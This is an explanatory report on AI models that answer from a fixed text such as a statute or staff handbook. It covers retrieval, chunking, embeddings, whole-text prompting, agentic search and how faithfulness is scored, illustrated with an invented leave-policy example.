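# Language model assistants built on a fixed text: how faithful they are and how they fail

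## What is an assistant built on a fixed text, and when is its answer faithful?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude are examples. An assistant built on a fixed text is a language model set up to answer from one source, such as a statute or a company's staff handbook, or from a small closed set of sources. Its builder gives the model passages from the source with each question and instructs it to answer from those passages alone.

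That instruction competes with the model's trained-in knowledge, which is everything it absorbed in training. This includes a great deal of information about the world and a fair number of errors, and the model can produce both without a document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, which presents a Google test of how well models keep to a document, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that next-word prediction may teach a model important facts but mainly encourages plausible text. A model can easily produce a plausible sentence about annual leave without having seen the handbook.

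Recalling facts and keeping to a document are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one and mediocre at the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models on both. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62 per cent to GPT 5.1's 50 when answering from a supplied document, but 31 to GPT 5.1's 43 when answering factual questions from memory. Newer models have since replaced both, but the scores show why a builder can't assume the most knowledgeable model will keep to the document.

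Builders restrict an assistant to a fixed text, rather than let it use the model's wider knowledge, mostly because the text is authoritative. An employee asking about leave wants her employer's rule rather than what handbooks usually contain. A restricted assistant is also easier to check, because a reader can look up the relevant clause in the source. And some material is missing from the model's training data because it is private or too recent.

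The fixed text can be a statute. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 open-ended questions about the European Union's AI Act to eight assistants, five purpose-built and three assembled from general products. *TESSA* (2026) describes another assistant for the same Act, a customised ChatGPT meant for small firms without lawyers. The text can also be a textbook. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) measures how closely assistants adhere to a textbook when their instructions require a page reference for every statement. Developers have also built assistants on scripture, where the exact wording matters more than in any manual and readers have disagreed for centuries about what it means.

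The remaining kind of fixed text is an organisation's own policy. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 staff as it introduced a search tool that answers personnel questions from internal documents and links to them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is similar. According to *About GOV.UK Chat*, it uses only official guidance and links to the pages behind each answer. But that guidance runs to over 80,000 pages, according to *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a review by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which is part of a British tax charity. Evidence about such a large collection should be applied to a single text only with some care.

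### Four words and a handbook

An answer is *faithful* when the fixed text supports every claim in it, even if the text is wrong. It is *correct* when it is true, or right by an expert's standard, whether or not the text supports it. It is *complete* when it includes everything in the text that would change what the asker should conclude. It is *misapplied* when it states a real rule or view from the text but applies it to a case it doesn't cover.

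Researchers and agencies use "accurate" in different ways. In the test by Jacovi and colleagues, a response is accurate if every claim in it is supported by the prompt and its document (or needs no support), which is what faithful means here. GOV.UK Chat's standard is stricter. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90 per cent accuracy and explains that the inaccurate answers often addressed only part of the question. Percentages from the two sources are therefore not comparable.

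An invented staff handbook shows how the four properties separate. Its rules on unused leave run as follows:

1. Employees may carry over five unused leave days into the next year.
2. This does not apply to staff on fixed-term contracts.
3. Line managers may approve more after long illness.

An employee on a fixed-term contract was ill for four months and asks to carry over eight days. Here are five answers an assistant might give.

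| Answer | What the employee reads | Faithful? | Correct? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Clause 2 excludes you from the five-day carry-over. Clause 3 lets line managers approve more after long illness, but the text does not say whether that reaches fixed-term staff." | Yes | Yes, about the handbook | Yes |
| Invented | "You can carry over ten days if you send in a doctor's note." | No | No | No |
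| Shallow | "Conditions apply to carrying over leave. Please ask HR." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misapplied | "You may carry over five days." | No | No | No |
| General knowledge | "By law, you can carry over leave that illness kept you from taking." | No | Perhaps | No |

The handbook doesn't settle whether the employee can carry over eight days, so the faithful answer is neither yes nor no, even though this looks less satisfying than the other answers. "More" in clause 3 could mean more than the five days of clause 1, in which case someone who can't carry over those five days has nothing to add to. Or clause 3 could be a separate power that covers anyone who has been seriously ill. An assistant that picked one reading and presented it as the rule would be adding to the handbook. The faithful answer is a form of *abstention*, which means declining to answer or stating that the text does not settle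 the question. If the assistant dropped the second sentence of that answer, "Clause 2 excludes you from the five-day carry-over" would still be faithful, word for word, but the employee would not learn that she has a reason to talk to her manager.

The invented answer is a *hallucination*, a statement presented as grounded in the source when the source does not support it. Neither the ten days nor the doctor's note appears in the three clauses. But the answer sounds like a handbook rule, and it is more specific and more welcome than the true answer, so the reader cannot tell from its tone that it is invented.

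Nothing in the shallow answer is false, so counting unsupported claims is a poor way to measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed report. The reply, that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges, is fully grounded but useless. Their scoring therefore disqualifies any response that fails to address the request, however well supported it is. In the handbook case, the shallow answer also sends the employee to HR, although clause 3 gives the decision to the line manager.

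The misapplied answer is probably the hardest to catch. An employee who looks up clause 1 will find the five days there. Clause 2 makes the answer wrong, and whether a checker notices depends on what the checker compares the answer with. *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing company question-answering tools, has a grading model look for support only in the retrieved passages, which are those the assistant's search step found. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of similar tools, likewise defines faithfulness by the evidence available to the model. If the search found clause 1 but missed clause 2, "employees may carry over five days" would pass either test. Measured against the whole handbook, "you may carry over five days" fails. The narrower definition is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know which component broke. The definition of faithful given above refers to the fixed text rather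 than the retrieved passages because only the whole handbook counts for the employee.

### Faithful but wrong, right but unfaithful

The fifth answer may well be better advice than the first. Suppose the firm is in the United Kingdom. According to the government guide *Holiday entitlement*, a worker with regular hours who could not take leave because of sickness can carry over up to 20 of the 28 days of statutory entitlement. NHS Employers' *Accrual of statutory annual leave and sickness* adds that the worker must use those days within 18 months of the end of the leave year. Four months of illness is well past the usual threshold for long-term sickness, which is more than four weeks according to *Sick pay and holiday pay*, from the British workplace advice body Acas. If the employee's eight days are part of her statutory entitlement and she did not take them because she was ill, she probably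 has a right to carry over all eight, even if her manager disagrees.

Clause 2 may itself be unlawful. *Fixed-term employment contracts*, another UK government guide, summarises rules that the handbook doesn't mention. Under these rules, an employer must not treat fixed-term workers less favourably than permanent colleagues doing largely the same job unless it can show a good business reason.

The faithful answer describes the handbook accurately but could still give the employee a false idea of her rights. The answer from general knowledge is unfaithful, and it may be true or false. The three clauses don't show which country's law applies, and what the model learned about that law in training could be out of date or slightly wrong. The employee believes she is reading her employer's policy, but the handbook has no clause she can check the answer against.

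*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that labels faithfulness and correctness separately. Annotators first marked each sentence of an answer as faithful or unfaithful to the supporting documents. A different annotator then judged whether the sentence was factually correct, consulting the web and reference works where needed. All four combinations are possible. The general-knowledge answer, if true, is unfaithful but correct, and the claim about ten days with a doctor's note is unfaithful and incorrect. Faithful but incorrect answers arise mostly when the source is mistaken or outdated. In *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering*, tairc gives the example of a benefits assistant that searches its manual perfectly but answers incorrectly because the manual is outdated.

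Legislation goes out of date in the same way. Virgolin and colleagues' questions cover the AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026. In late July, an amending regulation introduced new deadlines and prohibitions, including one on "nudifier" systems. An assistant that still uses the earlier text can misstate the current law even when it reports that text without error.

Ma and colleagues introduce the problem with an example that is less clear-cut than they suggest. A document gives 1949 as the year the novel *1984* was published. Asked when George Orwell wrote it, a model answers 1949, but the right year is 1948. They treat this as over-reliance on a source that is true but misleading. A strict reader would also call the answer unfaithful, because the document contains nothing about when Orwell wrote the book. Many answers considered "faithful but wrong" may similarly include a small unsupported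 step that nobody noticed because the number matched the one in the source.

Researchers disagree about what an assistant should do when its trained-in knowledge conflicts with the source. Ma and colleagues think the emphasis on faithfulness has gone too far and want models that weigh documents against what they learned in training. Jacovi and colleagues bar outside knowledge altogether, even where it conflicts with the document. The first position suits open web search, where any given page may be unreliable. The second seems the better default for a fixed text such as an employee handbook, because people consult the handbook to find out what it provides, and an assistant that silently corrects it doesn't tell them that. The assistant can still follow the faithful answer with a labelled warning that employment law may give the employee more than the handbook does.

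An assistant can answer correctly without being faithful to its text. The AI Act is public, so a model could answer many questions about it from memory. Virgolin and colleagues chose not to measure whether answers rested on the passages each assistant had retrieved, because asking competitors to reveal those passages might have discouraged them from entering. Their scores therefore measure how correct the assistants were about the Act, but not how many of the correct answers came from the text.

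### When the asker will act on the answer

The differences between the five answers matter to the employee because she will act on the one she gets, though they are fairly small for a reader who is merely curious. With the faithful answer, she goes to her line manager. With the invented one, she gets a doctor's note and plans around ten days that she doesn't have. With the shallow one, she loses an afternoon. With the misapplied one, she may miss out on three days of leave because she never asks for them, or book five days and then have to cancel them.

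Checking would catch some of this, but people often don't check. In the company that Ali and colleagues studied, 13 of 25 surveyed employees never or rarely clicked the sources under a generated answer. The sample is tiny, and some of those employees may have had what they needed, but one interviewee thought colleagues trusted the tool because it was internal. A professional tone doesn't show that an answer is correct either. In the AI Act test, 99 per cent of judgments on professional tone were passes, while the share of single-turn questions answered with every required point correct ranged from 63 per cent for the weakest assistant to 90 per cent for the strongest.

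The person who asked usually bears the loss from a wrong answer. When LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether giving a house to a sister would trigger capital gains tax, the assistant replied that no tax would arise. It omitted the rule that tax law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so the taxpayer could face a bill and remains responsible for getting the tax right. Sometimes the organisation bears the loss instead. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts how a passenger relied on an airline chatbot's advice that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, which another page of the airline's website contradicted. A Canadian tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, and *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that it awarded him $650.88. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, observes that the decision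 leaves unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence. The tribunal held that the airline had to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

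## How does the assistant find the passages it needs, and how does it miss them?

Most assistants built on a fixed text use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program searches the text for passages that resemble the question and gives them to the language model, which writes the answer. This search can cause the misapplied answer about unused leave if it returns clause 1 of the handbook but misses clause 2.

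RAG became standard when language models could take in only a few pages at a time. Many current models have a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) large enough for a whole book, so a builder can also skip the search and give the model the entire text. Another option is to give the model tools to search, read and search again, which engineers call agentic search. All of these designs can miss evidence, though at different points.

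### Cutting the text into chunks

Before anyone asks a question, the builder converts the source to plain text and cuts it into chunks, short pieces that a program can search separately. The conversion alone can introduce errors. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) converted the 780-page annual accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. Their converter turned printed interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 per cent into 1100 and 1000, because it put the decimal points in a different table cell from the digits. Only 3 per cent of the rows with numbers had errors of this kind, but no search method can repair them.

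Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a typical RAG system to study its mistakes. They split documents into chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each chunk repeated the last 25 tokens of the previous one, so that a sentence at the boundary might stay whole. Very small chunks break up explanations, while large ones mix several topics, which makes the relevant sentence harder to find and gives the model more irrelevant text that could mislead it.

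The handbook's three clauses are short enough to fit in one such chunk. In a real handbook each might be a paragraph long, and the boundary could easily fall between clauses 1 and 2. The second chunk would then begin "This does not apply to staff on fixed-term contracts", with nothing to show what "this" refers to. Clause 3 has the same problem, since "more" is unclear without the five days in clause 1. Neither a person nor a search program could tell from either clause alone that it was about carrying over leave.

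Leung and colleagues found this happening in their own system. Someone asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. One chunk names the Philippines and attributes its risk of natural disasters to its location. The next chunk has the answer, that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where 60 per cent of the world's typhoons form, but it never uses the name "Philippines". The search returned the first chunk and missed the second, and the assistant answered vaguely that the causes were location, climate and topography.

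Splitting the text into chunks does even more damage to tables. In the Gujarat accounts, a figure takes its unit, either the lakh (100,000) or the crore (10 million), from a heading that is typically 13 lines further up. When Tamang and colleagues cut the text into chunks of 800 characters, 67 per cent of the chunks with figures had no unit in them, so a reader could be wrong by a factor of 100. They then wrote a program that copied the relevant headings into every chunk, which reduced the share without a unit from 18 per cent to 0.3 per cent at 2,000 characters per chunk. But between 27 and 30 per cent still lacked the financial year at every chunk size they tried, because the accounts print the year once for a table that runs over many pages. Much the same problem arises when a statute defines a term in one article and uses it fifty articles later.

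Splitting the text at paragraphs or section headings helps, where the source has them. Leung and colleagues also ran their system on a dataset whose makers had prepared self-contained paragraphs by hand, and found no chunking errors, but few builders have a text prepared this way.

### Matching chunks to the question

A program called an embedding model next turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (often a thousand or so) that stands for the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a list of the same length, and the system compares the two by their cosine similarity:

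cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (|q| × |c|)

The q's are the numbers for the question, and the c's are the numbers for the chunk. The length |q| is the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ², and |c| is calculated the same way. A result of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have little in common.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and the question "Can I carry over eight days of leave?" became (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. The comparison with three chunks of the handbook, using invented numbers for the chunks, looks like this.

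| Chunk | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1, on carrying over five days | (2, 1, 2) | (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) | 0.89 |
| A paragraph on how to book leave | (3, 0, 4) | (6 + 0 + 4) / (3 × 5) | 0.67 |
| Clause 2, "This does not apply…" | (2, −1, 2) | (4 − 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) | 0.44 |

The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, where the builder sets k in advance. With k = 2, the model receives clause 1 and the paragraph on booking leave, but not clause 2. Raising k to 3 would include clause 2 in this small example, but a real handbook may have dozens of chunks that mention leave and would outrank it. The employee could also get clause 2 retrieved by mentioning her fixed-term contract in the question, but she would have to know that the contract matters, which is what she is asking the assistant to tell her.

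The method scores each chunk separately, without checking whether the chosen chunks together contain everything the question needs. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten chunks included at least one of the needed facts for 82 per cent of the questions, but all of them for only 19 per cent. The test used a collection of 609 articles rather than a single text, but a question about a rule with an exception also needs two facts, and finding only one of them gives the employee the wrong answer.

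The problem also occurs within a single document. Tamang and colleagues asked for the difference between the fiscal deficit and the revenue surplus in the Gujarat accounts. The two figures are 47 lines apart in the same statement, but the top eight chunks never included both. The assistant correctly said it couldn't answer, which is about the best outcome after a failed search. A question about the whole text is even harder for this method, because no single chunk resembles it.

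Embeddings can match meanings even where the words differ, but only up to a point. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by hiding a remark in a long text that a character called Stuart had been vegan for years, then asking which character couldn't eat brandade, a dish made with fish. In one version, they also hid a second sentence stating the background fact needed for the answer. In a text of a million characters, the search had to return 920 lines, more than a fifth of the text, to include both sentences.

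The older alternative is keyword search, which ranks passages by how many of the question's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. On the Gujarat accounts, the assistant answered 51 per cent of 51 questions correctly with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. With embeddings it answered 16 per cent correctly, which rose to 35 per cent after the researchers tuned the chunk size and k. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, found that embeddings did better than BM25 on the Qur'an. On a measure of how well the top five verses match the question, where 1 is perfect, their embedding model scored 0.138 and BM25 0.094.

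The most likely explanation is how often people use the text's own words. Someone looking for a figure in the accounts will name the row it is printed in, while someone with a religious question will seldom use the wording of the verse. An embedding model also has trouble telling apart thousands of near-identical numbers. An employee who writes "holiday" where the handbook uses "leave" is closer to the person with the religious question. Many systems therefore combine the two methods, though neither did well on the Qur'an.

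### Reranking, and the prompt

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks and determines which of them the language model sees. The embedding model processes the question and each chunk separately, while the reranker processes them together, so it is more likely to recognise that a chunk answers the question. It is also slower, so builders run it only on the chunks the first search returned, and it can't recover anything that search missed.

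A reranker can, however, discard a relevant passage that the first search found. The system that Leung and colleagues built retrieved eight chunks and kept five. One question asked which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer prison sentence. The search found the chunk with Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off. The assistant wrongly answered that Torres's four-year sentence was longer, though it noted that the context didn't mention Price's sentence.

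Adding a reranker doesn't reliably help either. On the Gujarat accounts, a system that merged keyword and embedding results and then reranked them answered 29 per cent of the questions correctly, well below keyword search alone. The reranker was a small general-purpose model, and Leung and colleagues advise training one on the kind of text it will rank.

In the last step, the program sends the language model a prompt containing the surviving chunks, the question and some instructions. Leung and colleagues told their model to answer from the given context, be concise, cite the document and say "I don't know!" rather than make something up. The chunks usually come without their headings, so the prompt may not show which part of the source they come from. Banerjee and colleagues tried to restore this information for questions about research papers by putting each paper's title and abstract around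 the retrieved paragraphs. Scores rose for four of the five models and fell for the fifth, though on only 38 questions. The model can still misread or add to the right chunk when it comes with its heading, but those errors have other causes.

### Which step goes wrong most often?

Leung and colleagues sorted errors into 16 types and assigned each type to the stage that causes it. Their system gave wrong answers to about 27 per cent of questions on English documents about finance, law and medicine, for a total of 832 errors. A language model classified all 832. The researchers also checked 406 by hand, confirmed that 377 were real errors, and labelled each with the earliest stage that had gone wrong.

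| Stage | Types of error | Classifier (832 errors) | People (377 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Chunks too small, chunks too large, or a passage cut off from what explains it | 29% | 20% |
| Retrieval | Needed chunk not found, chunks only loosely relevant, or words matched but not the intent | 31% | 43% |
| Reranking | Needed chunk ranked too low, or irrelevant chunk ranked too high | 7% | 12% |
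| Generation | Eight types, including failing to abstain, inventing, misreading and miscalculating | 33% | 25% |

By either count, at least two thirds of the errors began before the language model wrote anything. The most common errors were failing to find a needed chunk (229 errors) and cutting a passage off from its context, as with the Philippines (207). The classifier attributed only 34 errors to invented content, though that problem gets far more public attention.

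The exact shares deserve little trust. The classifier agreed with people on the stage in 57.8 per cent of cases and on the type in 40.3 per cent. Assigning stages at random, in the same proportions as the people and the classifier, would have produced about 28 per cent agreement. When the classifier and people disagreed, the classifier tended to attribute the error to the language model, and people to the search. This may be partly because the classifier counted an error as one of generation if more than half of the needed chunks reached the language model. Suppose that clauses 1 and 2 reach the model, clause 3 doesn't, and the assistant tells the employee that she can't carry over any leave. The classifier would attribute this error to the model, even though the model never received clause 3, which covers long illness.

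The system also used a small language model from 2024, Llama 3 8B, and the researchers deliberately left the whole pipeline untuned. A newer model would probably misread passages less often, so an even larger share of the remaining errors would come from the search.

Some of those errors are easy to fix. When Leung and colleagues switched to cutting the text at the ends of sentences and passed more chunks to the model, the number of errors fell from 832 to 534. Passages cut off from their context fell from 207 to 78 and missed chunks from 229 to 122, while errors in writing the answer rose slightly, from 272 to 288.

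Neither change helps much when the text spreads a rule over several places, as legislation often does. Kővári, Ghafourian and colleagues (2025), in *Let's have a Chat with the EU AI Act*, give the example of a request to list the eight areas in one of the Act's annexes. The Act's definition of high-risk systems refers to this annex, but a search for chunks about high-risk systems may find the definition and miss the annex. They propose graph-based retrieval, in which a language model first records the things the text mentions and the relations between them. The system can then follow those links from the definition to the annex.

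The idea is plausible, but Kővári and colleagues don't test it in the paper. They had built only the plain version for the AI Act and planned to build the graph version next. They report no scores for either version, and the gains they expect are based on other people's work on other texts.

### Giving the model the whole text

If the text fits in the context window, the builder can skip chunking, embedding and reranking and put the entire handbook in the prompt with the question and the instructions. Clause 2 still follows clause 1, so it's clear what "this" refers to, and no program has to select the relevant clauses in advance. Even the Gujarat accounts, at 1.7 million characters, fit in a window of a million tokens.

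The model can still overlook a passage that is in its input. Banerjee and colleagues recount two earlier findings. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues showed that models did worse when the needed information was in the middle of a long input than when it was at the beginning or the end. A 2025 paper by Yufeng Du and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the input gets longer, even when the input is certain to contain the right passage. The first finding suggests that a model would be more likely to miss an exception halfway through a long handbook than one on its first page.

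It is less clear how far this still holds for newer models. Banerjee and colleagues placed two facts at random points among unrelated statements and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98 per cent of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. The test was easy because the facts stood out from everything around them. Scores differed much more between models on the brandade questions, which share few words with the evidence. With both hidden sentences in the text, two open models, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly in 79 per cent and 28 per cent of cases respectively. This matters to organisations that run an open model on their own computers to keep their documents confidential.

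*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whole-text prompting with 1,124 questions about 103 novels. Accuracy was about 6 points lower over all the novels, which ran to as many as a million tokens, than over those of up to 128,000. Among the models that could take in the longest books, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy held steady. Some models also stopped following a simple formatting instruction when the input was long. They might stop following an instruction to answer only from the text in the same way, but *SagaScale* didn't test that.

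Whole-text prompting also gave the model over 150 times as much text to process for each question. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens, while the plain retrieval system in the same test passed on about 1,500.

### Letting the model search

In agentic search, the language model receives the question and tools such as a keyword search and a command that displays a given page. It runs a search, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. For example, the assistant might search the handbook for "carry over", find clause 1, and display the lines below it, which contain clauses 2 and 3. It could then search for "fixed-term" to check other chapters for more on the subject. Because the model chooses what to display after seeing where the evidence is, it can read a rule together with its exception, even where a chunk boundary would have separated them.

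Bhatia and colleagues compared this with plain retrieval over the Qur'an. They wrote 3,810 short questions in Arabic and English, each with a single accepted answer, and split the Qur'an into its 6,236 verses. The plain system gave the model the five verses most similar to the question. The agentic system could search by meaning, read particular verses and search within a chapter. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 79 per cent of a sample of 200.

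Agentic search raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B from 38.9 per cent with plain retrieval to 48.9 per cent, and that of the larger Fanar-2-27B from 51.5 to 57.3 per cent. When asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins, the small model confused dawn with sunrise under plain retrieval, but with agentic search it gave the accepted answer, true dawn, and cited a verse. In a sample of 36 questions that only the agentic system got right, the plain system declined to answer 24 and answered 12 wrongly. With agentic search, the small model used three times as many tokens and took 3.5 seconds per question rather than 0.5.

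These scores measure whether answers were correct and are weaker evidence of whether the answers came from the Qur'an. Over a quarter of the questions were about inheritance law, and others were about the Prophet's biography or Islamic history, where much of the evidence is outside the Qur'an. Fanar-2-27B got 48.7 per cent right without retrieval, so many of its correct answers with agentic search could have come from knowledge it learned in training.

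The benefit depends heavily on the tools. On the Gujarat accounts, an agent with keyword search and a command for displaying lines got 59 per cent of the questions right. The same agent with only an embedding search got 27 per cent, because repeated searches of a poor index didn't make up for the information lost when the text was split into chunks. The 59 per cent isn't reliably better than the 51 per cent from a single keyword search, which cost a third as much. Tamang and colleagues point this out, and they acknowledge that they wrote the questions and added some after learning where chunk-based retrieval was weak.

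Other results suggest the same about tools. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) found that agents did better with keyword search than with embedding search for every combination of model and software it tested, though the test used 116 questions about old chat conversations. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) reports that giving agents an outline of each document's sections and a tool for reading one section at a time, instead of only keyword search, raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.74 at lower cost. Statutes and handbooks nearly always have such an outline.

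An agent can also stop searching too early. Du and colleagues found that models which tended to answer confidently when they were wrong did worse in agentic search, probably because they stopped before they had found enough. An agent may also not search at all. Plain RAG runs a search for every question, but in agentic search the model chooses whether to search, and it may choose differently the next time.

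In *AquiLLM*, Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that an astronomy research group uses on its own documents. Five astronomers asked it ten questions about a set of 31 documents, repeating each question up to three times, and rated 141 answers. For the same question, the assistant sometimes ran a search and sometimes didn't, in some cases answering with no visible search after an earlier attempt had searched successfully. The researchers didn't count how often this happened. They also report faults in how the interface displayed searches, so some of the missing searches may have run without being shown.

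If this happens with the handbook, the employee could ask her question twice and get one answer from the handbook and then another from the model's general knowledge. Both would appear in the same chat window, in the same tone.

The astronomers' ratings also show that the search worked worst for questions that required a comparison. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, answers to these questions averaged 3.0, while answers to questions that asked for a single fact averaged 4.2. One astronomer said that "when asked to reason across papers it fell apart". Each average is based on only three or four different questions.

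### Which works best on one long text?

Du and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because each of their questions concerns a single book. They discarded questions that any of four leading models could answer without the book, so memory helped little. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by models with million-token context windows.

| Model | Plain retrieval | Agentic search | Whole novel |
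|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

The three stronger models scored much higher when the prompt included the entire novel, but the smallest model gained almost nothing from it. The scores with plain search were close together across all the models, which suggests that the search limited every model to about the same level.

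The comparison is somewhat unfair to retrieval. The plain system passed on only three chunks of 512 tokens, and the agent had to use the same embedding index, with no keyword search and no way to turn to the next page. Novels are also unlike rule books, and the models date from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. But in *LongR* (2026), a model trained to reason over long inputs also beat both plain and agentic retrieval on a mixed set of long texts. In Banerjee and colleagues' test on sets of eleven research papers, all five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better with the complete papers than with retrieved paragraphs. With retrieval, the models refused to answer 24 to 40 per cent of the questions that the papers did answer, compared with 13 to 18 per cent with the complete papers.

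Better agents may have narrowed the gap. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a single book as a file and let them search it however they could. One agent program, Codex, searched for the names in the question and read only the passages around them. Giving it a prepared index with a short description of each chapter made no difference. Two other programs, Pi and Claude Code, did as well or better with the index in nearly every test. With one of the models, a conventional pipeline of retrieval and reranking did worse than the agents on every set of questions, whether or not the agents had an index. The paper didn't test whole-text prompting, so its results don't show whether a good agent now matches it.

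When a handbook or statute fits comfortably in a strong model's context window, the evidence favours giving the model the whole text. Agentic search makes more sense when the text is too long or when including all of it costs too much per question, provided the agent can search by keyword and read the text around what it finds. Plain retrieval is the cheapest option, but it is also the most likely to separate a rule from its exception.

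Some form of index seems necessary when the source contains many texts. When He and colleagues gave Codex twenty books instead of one, it scored 0.26 on open questions in English without an index and 0.46 with one. GOV.UK Chat draws on a far larger collection of guidance.

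## How is faithfulness to a text measured?

Builders need to grade an assistant's answers before they can compare search methods or decide whether the assistant is ready for use. People can do this by checking each answer against the text, but that is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check one machine-written biography, usually under 160 words, against Wikipedia. A builder who adjusts the chunk size or the prompt every few days can't pay for hundreds of these checks each time. Most therefore leave the grading to a program, usually another language model.

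### Counting the supported claims

A single verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is too crude for a long answer. Min and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and checked every fact separately.

FActScore = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

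A model's score is the average across its answers, excluding those where it declined to answer. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58 per cent, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5 per cent. Min and colleagues deliberately checked whether Wikipedia supported each fact, not whether the fact was true, so in this report's terms they measured faithfulness rather than correctness.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, adapted the method to RAG. One prompt tells a language model to break an answer into statements, and another asks it whether the retrieved passages support each one. The faithfulness score is

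F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number the model judged to be supported. The measure is still in use, for instance in *ragR* (2026), a testing package for the programming language R.

Suppose the assistant tells the employee: "Staff can carry over unused leave into the next year, up to five days, but not if they are on fixed-term contracts. After a long illness, a line manager can approve more. You must send in a doctor's note."

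| Claim | Supported by the handbook? |
|---|---|
| Staff can carry over unused leave into the next year | Yes, clause 1 |
| The limit is five days | Yes, clause 1 |
| Fixed-term staff are excluded | Yes, clause 2 |
| A line manager can approve more after long illness | Yes, clause 3 |
| The employee must send in a doctor's note | No |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. It depends partly on how the model splits the answer, since merging the first two claims would make it 3/4, or 0.75. It also gives every claim the same weight. If the assistant had replaced the doctor's note with a false claim that fixed-term staff may carry over ten days, the score could still be 0.8, but the employee would be much worse off.

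Min and colleagues list among their assumptions that all facts carry equal weight, that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself or overlap. They chose biographies because these satisfy the assumptions fairly well. The handbook doesn't satisfy them, because clause 3 has two plausible readings and clause 2 takes away from some staff what clause 1 gives to all. Most statutes have the same features.

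### Three ways to check a claim

The check that takes the least compute uses embeddings. A program accepts a claim if its cosine similarity to some passage in the text is high enough. But high similarity only shows that the claim and the passage are about the same thing, so the program can accept a claim that the passage doesn't support, or even one that negates it.

Similarity scores based on word counts can be high for contradictory sentences and low for paraphrases. "Fixed-term staff may carry over leave" has six words, counting "fixed-term" as one, and "Fixed-term staff may not carry over leave" adds only "not". The cosine similarity of their word counts is 6 / (√6 × √7), or 0.93, although the sentences contradict each other. "Temporary employees lose unused holiday at year end" means nearly the same as the second sentence but shares no words with it, so their similarity is 0. An embedding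 model would recognise the paraphrase much better and may separate the contradictory pair a little further, but a contradiction that depends on one word is still easy to miss. So is a change from "five days" to "ten days".

An entailment model is built to judge whether one text implies another. Its developers train it on pairs of texts labelled for this, so it learns that "not" matters. It tends to miss support that is spread out or indirect. *SummaC*, an early checker of this type, compared the document and the summary one pair of sentences at a time. A program that works this way would probably reject the claim that fixed-term staff may not carry over five days, because clause 1 has the five days, clause 2 has the exclusion, and neither implies the claim alone. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, also observe that entailment checkers struggle with subtle distortions and with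 the variety of errors that language models make.

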